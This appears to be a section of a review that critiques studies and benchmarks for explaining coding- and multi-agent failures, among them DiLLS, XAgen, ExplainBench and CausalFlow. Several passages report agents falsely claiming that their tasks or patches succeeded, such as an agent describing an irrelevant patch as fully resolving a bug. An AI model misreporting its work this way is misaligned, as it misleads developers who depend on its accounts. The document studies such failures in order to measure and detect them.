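Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS, their layered summary of a run, on 12 people who had all developed multi-agent systems. The study used four runs in which Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of five agents, had given wrong answers to four different questions from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. Each participant had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two runs, one with DiLLS and one with only the logged operations. Three people diagnosed each run with DiLLS, and three diagnosed it with only the logs.

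| | DiLLS | Logs only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures named per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis (out of 5) | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Share of failures that all three readers named | 58% | 20% |

The differences in failures named and in confidence were statistically significant. Participants also reported a lighter mental load with DiLLS. The advantage was clearest for impractical plans and for planned actions that the agents had skipped. Both are hard to spot in a log because the reader must compare the plan with operations that may be hundreds of lines away.

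However, nobody checked whether the failures participants named were correct. Sheng and colleagues explain that ground truth is hard to provide because a diagnosis depends partly on the developer's experience and opinions. They asked participants to point to evidence for each failure and describe how they would address it, but participants did not change the agents to test their ideas. The DiLLS users may have found an average of 3.67 real failures each, or they may have found 2.25, like the people with logs, and added 1.42 false alarms.

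A real failure can also be unrelated to the wrong answer. One developer whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed before building DiLLS pointed out that later actions sometimes make up for an earlier failure. In the sales example, a participant who named the timeout and the weak check at step 31 would score two, while a participant who named only the wrong column would score one.

Ground truth is hard to establish for runs like these. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs on GAIA questions. Earlier annotators had marked one decisive step in each run, and Ma and colleagues considered that label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, the lead agent told the web agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked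 on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the marked step.

But even if researchers can't tell which failure was decisive, they can check whether each reported failure happened. If a participant claims that the agents skipped an action, someone who has not seen the summary can look for that action in the log. Such checks would at least have exposed the false alarms.

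At least one mark in DiLLS was misleading. The system relies partly on the agents' own assessments to identify which actions failed and which operations made progress. On the question about the dog article, the agents followed an updated plan, found the article's address a second time but still couldn't get the information from it, and counted this as progress. One participant was puzzled, opened the details and concluded that the agents had ignored what they already knew from the earlier plan. She found this failure because she doubted the mark, and the study doesn't show how often other participants accepted marks that were wrong.

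This makes the rise in confidence hard to interpret. Six participants valued the marks for helping them confirm or refine what they already suspected. One of the six said that with logs alone, he often worried that he had missed other explanations and kept checking. Losing that worry saves him time if the marks are right, but if they are wrong, he also loses the checking that would have protected him.

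### Three readers of one summary

Agreement might seem to make up for the missing ground truth, because a failure that three people identify independently is more likely to be real than one that only one of them identifies. On this reasoning, the rise in agreement from 20% to 58% shows that DiLLS made people more accurate by helping everyone see real failures that readers of the logs found only by luck.

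The reasoning requires the three people to make their mistakes independently, but with DiLLS they all read the same summary. If the summary wrongly marks an action as failed, all three may report that action.

People who see the same suggestions tend to converge on them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes of quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. Without the suggestions, only 8% of the labels the model had chosen were applied by all five people, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. People with suggestions generally reported more confidence in their answers but did no better on check questions with a clear answer.

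Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4's labels against an answer key made from people's labels. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 out of 1 when the key came from people who had worked alone, and the same labels scored 0.79 when it came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Using the majority view of DiLLS users as ground truth could make the summary look accurate in the same way. The labelling task was subjective and the participants were crowdworkers, so developers who can open a log may be harder to sway.

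Some of the extra agreement among readers using DiLLS probably arose because they named more failures. Sheng and colleagues sorted the failures into four types and assessed agreement on the types, so two people who noticed different skipped actions in the same run would apparently count as agreeing. The published percentages fit agreement on 7 of 12 combinations of run and type with DiLLS, and 2 of 10 with logs. If those counts are right, the average reader named about 2.4 of the four types with DiLLS and 1.4 with logs. If readers had named types at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 24% of the types anyone named with DiLLS, and 6% with logs.

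The actual figures, 58% and 20%, are well above those levels, so the readers were responding to something in the runs or the summaries, but the percentages can't show which. If each reader had received a separately generated summary, an error in one would have misled only one reader, although a model may well repeat the same mistake across summaries.

The study gives fairly good evidence that a layered summary gets developers to notice and report more possible problems in 20 minutes, especially problems with plans, and that they find the work less tiring. This could be valuable at the start of debugging, when a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

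### A model as judge

In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe XAgen, a tool that draws a team of agents as a flowchart. A language model judges the output of each task, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" and giving a reason. A ring on the flowchart shows each task's average performance over past runs. Users can also comment on an output, and the judge takes their comments into account next time.

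The judge receives the task description, the expected output, any comments from users and the agent's final answer, but not the trace. It can therefore detect that a table lacks a column, but it has no evidence about why the agent left it out or whether an earlier agent caused the omission. In the sales example, it would receive a request for the quarter's total and a number, with nothing to indicate that the number was too low.

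Wang and colleagues tested XAgen with eight people from the organisation where it was developed. The participants tried to improve two teams of agents, one that designed a web page and one that surveyed research on a topic. The researchers had deliberately set both up badly, so that the web page, for example, came out without its styling. Each participant used XAgen for one team and, for the other, raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial dashboard for monitoring agents. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction.

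Wang and colleagues planted the faults, so they could have counted how many each participant repaired, but they published only ratings. In the study by Moraru and colleagues, people also preferred the model-written error messages, but these did not reliably help them fix the program. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They plan to measure how quickly people find errors and how accurately they correct them, and to test versions of the tool with one feature removed.

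The most informative result is that some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions. One participant found the judge's feedback reasonable and sometimes more thorough than their own, but that is a judgement of plausibility. If the judge's reasons had been mistaken, copying them would have put the mistake into the agents' instructions. Because the same judge scores the next run, an agent that follows its mistaken advice may well get a better score, and the user would see the ring improve.

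XAgen's ratings are reasonable evidence for which features to develop further. Participants liked the flowchart best and rarely used the comment feature, partly because sessions lasted only 20 minutes. The copying suggests that people will act on a model's verdict with little editing, so the verdicts' accuracy matters a great deal, but the study did not measure it.

### Reports that contain the answer

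Joshi did measure performance, and the results look much stronger. Each participant explained one coding-agent failure from the raw trace, one with a chatbot's help and one from Joshi's structured report. The ten developers had these average results:

| | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause accuracy | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
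| Time to understand the failure (minutes) | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Quality of the proposed fix (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The ten participants who were not developers improved even more, from 18% accuracy with the raw trace to 76% with the report. They did better with the report than developers did with a chatbot. The report may explain failures so well that a reader needs little technical knowledge, or the reader may only have to find the answer in the report and write it down.

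The second possibility is likely, at least for the fixes. The report lists recommended changes, and participants had to propose changes, which two experts then graded. According to Joshi, the experts noted that the recommendations had directly informed the better proposals. This also suggests that the experts could tell which proposals came from people who had read the report, which could have influenced their grades.

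In forward simulation, an explanation that gives away the model's answer will score very well, a problem researchers call leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) addresses this by sorting explanations by whether an observer can get the model's answer from the explanation alone. It then measures how much the explanations improve the observer's predictions in each group and averages the two results.

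Suppose observers are right 40% of the time without explanations. Of 100 explanations, 80 reveal the answer and raise accuracy to 95%, while the other 20 raise it to 45%. The ordinary average improvement is 45 percentage points (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 5). The adjusted average gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so it is 30 points (0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 5).

For debugging, a researcher could sort reports by whether they leak, meaning that someone can name the cause and the fix without opening the trace. Joshi's reports would probably almost all leak, because their purpose is to state the cause and the fix. That is fine in a debugging tool, since developers want to be told the right fix. (*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* likewise doesn't treat leakage as a sign of a bad explanation.) But if readers mostly repeat the report, the experiment mainly measures how often the report is right,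 which an expert could check by marking the reports, without recruiting participants.

The chatbot's explanation also contained an answer, because the standard prompt was to explain why the agent had failed and how to fix it. The difference between 68% and 89% may therefore mostly reflect how often each text contained the answer the scorer wanted. If the scorer used the same five categories as Joshi's system, the report had an advantage over a chatbot that described the same problem in other words.

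### How Joshi measured accuracy

Joshi doesn't give the rules for scoring root causes, but the scorer must have given partial credit. Each of the ten developers explained one failure per condition, so if the scorer had marked each explanation right or wrong, the averages would have been multiples of 10%. They were 42, 68 and 89%. The individual scores with the raw trace also had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, whereas right-or-wrong marks with an average near 42% would have one of about 50. Without the scoring rules, "89% accuracy" could mean that nearly everyone found the cause or that everyone found most of it.

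The results also depend on how difficult the failures were, and Joshi does not describe how failures were paired with conditions. An unlucky pairing probably can't explain the whole difference between 42% and 89%, but we can be less sure of the smaller difference between the chatbot and the report.

The failures were unusual because more than half occurred when the agent reached a limit set by the experimenter. Joshi ran the agent 87 times on short programming problems, varying the limit from one to ten rounds of work. The agent failed 32 times, and in 18 of those cases the recorded cause was reaching the limit without making progress. The system that writes the reports receives the limit as input, and raising it is one of its standard recommendations. A developer with the raw trace could also find the limit but had to pick it out of everything else, which is still much easier than noticing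 that a script has added up the wrong column.

Joshi's paper is also inconsistent about the causes of failure. The discussion attributes 43.8% of failures to planning, but the list of categories includes only one planning failure among the 32. Since 43.8% is 14 of 32, that figure may include every failure that did not reach the limit.

Eighteen of the 20 participants said without being asked that the report's diagram was extremely helpful or essential. But everyone who saw the diagram also saw the diagnosis and the recommendations, so the experiment can't show what the diagram contributed.

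The results support the claim that people who get a short report with a diagnosis and suggested fixes reach an answer much faster than people who get a raw trace, and that their answer is usually better if the report is right. They probably also do better than people using an ordinary chatbot, at least on simple failures that fit the report's categories.

### Wrong diagnoses

Joshi's system put six of the 32 failures into the wrong category. It was wrong on two of the 21 cases in which it expressed high confidence and on four of the other 11, so a warning on the uncertain cases would have covered four of the six errors. The study had no condition in which participants were deliberately given a wrong report. If Joshi had drawn the failures at random, about four of the 20 participants would have read a report based on a wrong category, but the results don't separate them from the rest. The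 study therefore doesn't show how often developers find the cause when the diagnosis is wrong, which is *a0* in the benefit formula.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, although it concerns faults in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, not faults in agents. In its developer study, 21 people with transformer experience each chose repairs for four real bugs, two with a tool's diagnosis and two without. The tool named the right root cause for only one of the four bugs. Participants still chose the correct repair in 83.3% of cases with the diagnosis, compared with 57.1% without it. For the three bugs whose root cause the tool got wrong, they chose correctly in 26 of 33 cases with the diagnosis and 16 of 30 without.

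So a wrong diagnosis can help, at least when it names the right part of the network. For all three bugs, the tool had named the faulty part correctly and was wrong only about the specific cause within it. These diagnoses resemble the one that blamed a date filter at step 14 and led the developer to the right script. No participant saw a diagnosis that named the wrong part, as the timeout explanation does. Participants also chose a repair without carrying it out, so if only one option concerned the part the tool had named, they could have picked it from the diagnosis alone.

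Confidence rose by 0.4 points out of 5 for the bug with the correct diagnosis and by 0.6 to 1.0 points for each of the three bugs with a wrong one. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only nine to 12 people per bug and condition, but people showed no sign of becoming warier when the diagnosis was wrong.

### Grading the repaired agent

A grader who reads a proposed fix may give credit for convincing text copied from a report. Running the repaired agent avoids this, because a copied fix then earns credit only if it works. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Insights Generator* to compare their own system, also called Insights Generator, with the coding agent Claude Code working with several helper agents. Both systems look for patterns across many traces. Twelve professional engineers who build agents each got one of the two reports, without knowing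 which system had written it, and had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Manglik and colleagues then ran each revised agent on 100 tasks that had not been used to write the reports.

The original agent passed 27.0% of these tasks. After the engineers' changes, it passed 57.4% on average with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the other. But when 12 experts rated the individual findings in the two reports without knowing their source, the averages were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts rated the less useful report slightly higher for correctness, and they agreed poorly with one another. A study that used only their ratings would have missed the difference in how much the reports helped engineers repair the agent.

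The difference was much smaller on a harder set of professional tasks. Agents that engineers revised using the Insights Generator report passed 20.5% of the tasks, compared with 18.4% for those revised using the other report and 19.4% for the original agent. The difference between the two reports fell just short of statistical significance. Engineers with the other report had two hours to improve the agent, but their versions scored slightly lower than the original on average, a drop that could easily be noise.

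All the engineers in a group read the same report, so the problem of the shared summary applies here too. Six engineers reading one report test that report six times but test the system that wrote it only once. Insights Generator might have written a worse report on another run, and the other system a better one.

The study also had no group that worked without a report. A separate experiment by Manglik and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They had a coding agent, instead of engineers, repeatedly improve a version of the spreadsheet agent that initially passed between 41 and 44% of its tasks. The spreadsheet agent reached 84% when the coding agent had reports from Insights Generator, and 78% when it had neither reports nor traces. Engineers may depend on reports more than a coding agent does. But without a group of engineers who had only the traces, the study cannot show how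 much of the rise from 27.0% to 57.4% came from the report and how much from having a professional work on the agent for 90 minutes.

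## Testing explanations for correctness without participants

Sheng and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the failures their participants named were real, and Joshi's experiment may mainly have measured how often the reports were right. Checking the explanations for correctness would have helped in both cases. Researchers can do this without participants, but they need an answer key that doesn't rest on someone's opinion. For explanations of software, they can often get one by running the program.

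### Questions answered from the explanation alone

HumanEvalExplain, an early test of this kind, has a model explain a piece of code and then write the code again using only its own explanation. According to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), the explanation gets credit if the new code passes its tests. This works for a single function, but a coding agent's report usually covers a change to a large program, and nobody could rebuild the program from that report.

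*ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. A language model reads a coding agent's explanation of its bug fix and answers questions about the bug and the fix from that text. If the explanation is informative and accurate, the model should answer correctly. The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with known fixes, and the answer key comes from running the code.

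Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese news article on the benchmark, describes four types of question:

| | The whole program | One place in the code |
|---|---|---|
| What the code should do | A test states a rule that the program should obey for any valid input, but a key part is missing. Which option completes it? | What value should this expression have here, at a point where the buggy and the properly fixed program differ? |
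| What the agent's patch does | What result does this test give before and after the patch? | What value does this expression have after the patch, or did the patch change nothing? |

Suppose a coding agent repairs the script in the sales example and explains its repair. A question about one place in the code might be what number the script should read there for a sale of three items at $12 each. A reader can work out that the answer is 36 if the explanation mentions the line total, but has no way to choose an answer if it only describes the new calculation as robust.

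Every question includes the option that the explanation doesn't contain enough information. Choosing it means that the explanation was too vague, while a definite wrong answer suggests that it was misleading. The distinction matters because a vague explanation slows a developer down, but a false one may lead her to approve a broken patch. On questions about what the whole program should do, explanations by an agent called trae-agent were too vague 32% of the time and led to wrong answers only about 5% of the time.

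Explanations of what the patch had achieved were more dangerous. Pan and colleagues found that they often described incorrect patches as correct. In a case that Sina describes, an agent called Lingxi changed a method that never ran when the bug occurred, so its patch could not have affected the bug. Its explanation still described the problem as fully resolved.

The agents that repaired the most bugs did not write the best explanations:

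| Agent | Bugs repaired | Explanation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% (first) | 0.558 (fourth) |
| OpenHands | 73% (fourth) | 0.597 (first) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% (fifth) | 0.435 (fifth) |

*(Lingxi and refact took second and third place in both rankings.)*

Trae-agent's low rank is a little surprising, because an agent that always claims success is right more often when more of its patches work. But OpenHands, in first place, leads fourth place by only 0.039. If each of the 297 bugs in the final benchmark supplied one question of each type, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 0.02, so the lead could be due to chance. Mini-SWE-agent is clearly behind, but its prompt doesn't include an instruction to explain its work, and adding a line or two might have changed its score.

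Nearly all the agents scored higher on the whole program than on particular places in the code. On questions about what the code should do, OpenHands scored 0.723 for the whole program and 0.353 for particular places. Such a report might be good enough for a developer who wants to know what the bug was about, but it would not be for one who has to decide whether a particular line is now right.

Pan and colleagues also built an audit agent, which runs additional tests to check an explanation and then revises it. It improved the explanations of every agent in the study. This is encouraging, since an auditor can discover that a patch doesn't work without being able to write one that does. However, improvement here means only that a model answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly.

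### How far to trust the benchmark

Pan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the reader, and deliberately chose a fairly weak model so that it would depend on the explanation instead of its own knowledge. To check how well it read, two researchers answered 40 randomly chosen questions and a third person settled their disagreements. The model's agreement with them came to 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

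**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

For example, if a person and a model agree on 80% of the questions and would agree on 33% by chance, kappa is 0.47 / 0.67, or 0.7. That is good agreement, but with 40 questions the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.9.

The choice of bugs is a weakness. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) connects the retirement with two problems that affect many coding benchmarks: models may have seen the material in training, and some of the official answers are wrong. A reader model that remembers a bug can answer questions about it even if the explanation is poor. A good control would be to ask the same questions with no explanation, or with a placebo explanation of a different bug. Wrong official fixes would introduce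 errors into the answer key, at least for questions about what the code should do.

The benchmark also leaves out 203 of the 500 bugs. In 13 cases the developers' own patch failed the tests, and in 67 recording the program's execution changed its behavior. One recording ran to 70 gigabytes. Pan and colleagues found no statistical sign that these exclusions biased the results.

A simpler approach is to check only the agent's claim that it finished the task, which is the claim that matters most to someone who has delegated it. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared such claims with the files saved from each run. Models labelled the evidence, but fixed rules produced the verdicts. Across 108 tasks, all five agent configurations sometimes falsely claimed to have finished. Of the 84 runs that the benchmark had scored as passes, only 22.6% passed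 all four of the study's checks. A run could also fail if its answer had no traceable computation behind it or if the result changed on repetition, so this figure does not measure how often agents made false claims.

### Looking for contradictions

Many explanations come without a set of test questions. Nguyen Tung and colleagues therefore tried to detect false explanations by questioning the model that wrote them. They collected 1,756 explanations from three program-repair systems and labelled them by hand.

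One bug was in a Java function that returned stored text without checking that there was any. A system called ReInFix identified the missing check. Another system, ThinkRepair, gave the incorrect explanation that the function should not have returned that text at all. Its patch was also wrong but passed all the available tests, so the explanation was a better clue than the test results that the patch was wrong.

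MetaReJ, the detector that Nguyen Tung and colleagues built, rewrites the buggy program into versions that look different but contain the same bug and versions that contain a different bug. It runs the tests to check that versions meant to keep the bug fail the same tests as the original. For each version, the model explains how to fix it, with its original patch in view. MetaReJ then prompts the model to judge whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes if the bug is the same and no if it is different.

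One version of the Java function used nested conditions and kept the bug, while another changed "greater than or equal to" to "greater than", which introduced a different bug. ThinkRepair wrongly rejected the explanation that applied to the original function and accepted the one that didn't. ReInFix judged both correctly. MetaReJ therefore flagged ThinkRepair's original explanation as incorrect and passed the one from ReInFix.

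On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect (precision), and it flagged 64% of all incorrect explanations (recall). It can miss a mistake that a model repeats consistently, because it detects inconsistency and does not check explanations against independent ground truth.

Despite MetaReJ's high precision, a developer who reads only the explanations it does not flag could still see many incorrect ones. If 693 of 1,000 explanations are incorrect and MetaReJ performs at its average precision and recall, it would flag about 444 incorrect explanations and about 39 correct ones. Of the roughly 517 left, about 249 (48%) would be incorrect.

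The filter could still make the explanations helpful rather than harmful. With the invented success rates from the benefit formula, a developer who read every explanation would find about 5 fewer causes per 100 failures than with the trace alone. If she read only the explanations that passed the filter and used the trace for the other failures, she would find about 6 more than with the trace alone. But that assumes she reads them as critically as before. She may well be less careful with a diagnosis if she knows it has passed the filter, and nearly half of the diagnoses that pass would be wrong.

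### Explanations that run

Another option is to write the explanation in a form that a computer can execute. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) explains a bug by three conditions: which inputs trigger it, what goes wrong inside the program, and what fault is visible from outside. The input condition and the visible fault condition together form a property-based test, which generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them. For example, a property-based test for a function that calculates reciprocals could check that multiplying each nonzero input by the function's output gives 1.

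The main example for AutoCodeSherpa is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. A user nested one function inside another and asked for a numerical value. SymPy should have returned 16, but it returned the unevaluated expression f(g(2)). In AutoCodeSherpa's explanation, the triggering inputs are whole numbers within a certain range, and the visible fault is that the result is still an expression. The internal condition is that one function has received another function as its argument, at a line that can't handle this.

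Kang and colleagues report that 85.7% of the input conditions, 79.7% of the internal conditions and 79.0% of the output conditions were accurate. A developer would usually want all three to be right. If the percentages cover the same bugs, all three are right for between 44% and 79% of the bugs, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

A developer can run an executable explanation against a proposed patch, which isn't possible with a prose explanation. If the explanation's test still fails, either the patch or the explanation is wrong. AutoCodeSherpa rejected 123% more incorrect patches this way than the best competing method. Its explanations also helped another repair system, Agentless, produce 60.7% more patches that passed the tests.

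However, a false explanation can still pass a test. Suppose the test for the timeout explanation is that whenever the connection times out, the sales total is wrong. With the faulty script, this is nearly always true, because the total is wrong whether or not the connection times out. The test shows that the explanation is false only if it includes a quarter in which every sale was of a single item. Price and line total are then equal, so the agent gets the right total despite the timeout. AutoCodeSherpa does look for such contrasts, since its internal conditions are supposed to hold only when the bug occurs.

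### Agents in a known environment

Explanations of an agent's choices are harder to test than explanations of a bug because they usually involve claims about alternatives. For example, the explanation "It went right because that was the safest way to the exit" is false if going up was safer. If the environment is small enough, a computer can calculate exactly which move was safer.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, did this in seven puzzles and simple games, including a slippery grid and the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. They described each one as a set of states, actions and probabilities. A program called a model checker then calculated V(*s*), the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from state *s*. The value of an action *a* is the average of V over the states it may lead to:

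**Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)**

Suppose an agent that moves right reaches the intended square 80% of the time and otherwise slides to another square. Its chance of success is 0.9 from the intended square and 0.4 from the other. The value of moving right is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If moving up has a value of 0.75, an explanation that describes up as the better move is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

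Gross and Spieker asked three language models questions with exact answers, such as which action was best, which of two states was safer and whether every successful route passed through a given state. They favoured hard cases, in which the options were nearly tied or a wrong answer looked especially tempting. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

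These tests concern facts about the environment. A model that fails them can't be relied on to explain any agent acting there, but passing doesn't rule out misdescribing a particular agent. For example, a model may correctly identify moving right as the best move while missing that the agent moves right everywhere.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested explanations against agents' actual behavior. They trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is not enough to explain what these agents do, because their goals differ. From each explanation, a language model derived five predictions about what the agent would do if the situation were changed in a specific way. The researchers then made each change, ran the agent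 and scored the explanation by the share of predictions that came true.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Model that reflects on its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX, which tests the claims in its draft | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The plain language model's explanations were almost perfectly fluent but predicted the agent's behaviour less accurately than the clumsy dashboard did. Asking a model to reconsider its draft hardly helped. Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, breaks a draft into claims and tries to refute each one before anyone reads the draft. If a draft says that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX discards the claim.

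Even 0.46 is a modest score, but it doesn't mean 54% of the statements were false. The tests for each explanation are derived from its own claims, so cautious claims may lead to easier tests than ambitious ones. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is. On that measure, FAX did about as well as the best of the others.

Both studies depend on an environment that the researcher can describe exactly or set to any state. Researchers can't do either with companies' file servers and websites. Gross and Spieker suggest that a model's performance in these small worlds indicates how far to trust it elsewhere. That is reasonable for ruling models out, but I would be surprised if 85% on a river-crossing puzzle carried over to a trace of 100,000 tokens.

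### When several steps contributed

So far the answer key has been a fact about a program or a game. For a diagnosis of an agent's failure, the answer key has to be a cause, and there may be several candidate causes.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Each failure is labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

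Three experts applied this definition by reading and discussing the logs, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. On their first pass, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, but nobody tested the labels by correcting the step and observing what happened. Ma and colleagues had doubts about 14 of the 29 decisive steps they reviewed, which suggests that such labels can be ambiguous even when experts agree on them.

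The best automated method in the study named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. The models tested are now old. Some of the misses may also come from the labels, and a method that chose a different but equally good step would be marked wrong.

Part of the ambiguity comes from how a cause is defined. Zhang and colleagues assume that once an error is corrected, every later step goes right, but in an actual rerun later steps can still go wrong. Suppose the sales agent reads the wrong column at step 14 and leaves out the last week of the quarter at step 40. Correcting only one of these errors still leaves the total wrong. If a cause is a step whose correction makes the run succeed, neither step caused the failure. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 14 caused it, because they would count the later omission as corrected too.

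The opposite problem arises when either of two corrections would have been enough, as with the column at step 14 and the check at step 31. Choosing the earlier one gives a unique answer, which makes scoring easier. But a developer might reasonably prefer the later one, because a better check would also catch other mistakes.

Researchers can avoid the question by labelling kinds of failure instead of causes. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and others published in 2025, has 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that MAST came from an analysis of 150 traces with expert annotators, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.88. That is higher than the agreement between people and the model in ExplainBench.

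Annotators can agree more easily on the kind of failure, but that agreement is less useful for repair. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists MAST's categories with short definitions. "Incorrect verification" would fit the check at step 31, and "fail to ask for clarification" would fit an agent that found two columns that might both be the "amount" and did not ask which to use. Two annotators could agree on both labels and still disagree about which failure led to the wrong total.

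Experts do not always agree on kinds of failure either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents working together had properly established the facts they shared. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.398. Models can disagree too. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the correct answer and a team of agents' final answer, and the models differed over the detailed cause of failure. They had little evidence, because they did not get the trace.

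### Changing a step and running the rest

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotators' judgement with an intervention. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow applies each one, recomputes the rest of the run and checks the result. If any of the three turns failure into success, the step counts as causally responsible. When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least text.

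CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics problems, where a single arithmetic error often explains the failure. It was 21.9% on a set of hard questions that required web searches. Many of those runs failed because the agent never found the information it needed, and correcting a single step could not supply it.

However, CausalFlow executed the result only for the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the 555 repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. These predictions may often be right, but they rely on the fallible judgement that the intervention was meant to remove. The counts for the programming tasks also don't add up, since the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.

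A successful repair doesn't always identify the fault. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that asks the model to improve its answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate, but with much larger edits. If the model rewrites most of the solution, a successful repair doesn't show what was wrong with the original.

A small edit can rescue a run even at a step that didn't cause the failure. In the sales example, the run succeeds if the column index is changed from 3 to 5 at step 14, or if the total that the agent enters at step 58 is replaced with the correct one. Under CausalFlow's rule, both steps would count as responsible, although step 58 only passed on a number that was already wrong. To rule this out, a correction should count only if the agent could have made it with the information it had at that step. Where agents vary from run to run, trying three corrections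 at every step also gives a run many chances to succeed by luck, so the unedited run needs repeating too, as it does when developers rerun agents by hand.

For a user study, this suggests choosing failures for which the definitions agree. If the annotators and a real rerun both point to step 14, a researcher can grade diagnoses with some confidence. Such failures are probably simpler than most, however, so the study may overstate how accurate diagnoses are in general. If the definitions disagree, accepting several answers would be fairer than marking a developer wrong for choosing the other step.

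### Models in place of readers

Models have very different roles in these tests. In ExplainBench, a model reads the explanation, and its answers are checked against the program's behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model chooses the predictions, which are checked against the agent's actions. When a model does the scoring, the result is closer to a plausibility rating than a test of correctness.

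Porbeck and colleagues found that higher explanation scores were associated with better repairs by language models. They used a model's judgement for some of their six criteria and simple calculations for others. An explanation passed for readability if a standard formula put it at a twelfth-grade level or below. It passed for its use of the evidence if it mentioned at least two line numbers or names from the code, which a false diagnosis can easily do. Porbeck and colleagues also sensibly compared the model's scores with people's ratings, but people and the model could both approve of the same convincing mistake.

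GPT-5-mini reads explanations differently from a developer. It reads an explanation of any reasonable length to the end and uses whatever it finds there. An agent could do very well on ExplainBench by listing the value of every variable at every step, but few developers would read past the first screen, so the score may overstate what they would learn from a long, accurate report. The model also has to accept what the explanation says, because it has nothing else to consult. A developer can open the file when a claim of complete success sounds too good, so the score may overstate the damage from a short report that exaggerates the agent's success.

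Some claims in an explanation can't be checked by running code. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that coding assistants often explain what their code does but leave out why that solution suits the project and which alternatives they considered. A test that confirms a patch works can't confirm that the patch was a better choice than changing the database, or that the agent ever considered doing so. If developers choose explanations by their scores on executable questions, agents' makers will have little reason to improve how agents explain their choices.

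All these methods estimate *c*, the term in the benefit formula for the share of explanations that are correct. They cost less than a user study and cover hundreds of cases instead of two or four. But the benefit also depends on how often developers find the cause when the explanation is correct, and that can be low. In Parnin and Orso's study, nine of the ten people who clicked on the faulty line kept looking. Raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.8 would achieve nothing if developers closed the tool's reports unread and went back to the trace.

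## What developers do with agents' accounts in real work

By watching developers at work, researchers can record how often explanations go unread. Logs of real sessions can show how often developers object to what an agent has told them. So far, most of the field evidence is about agents' reports of their own work rather than diagnoses from a separate tool.

### Reading the code before the explanation

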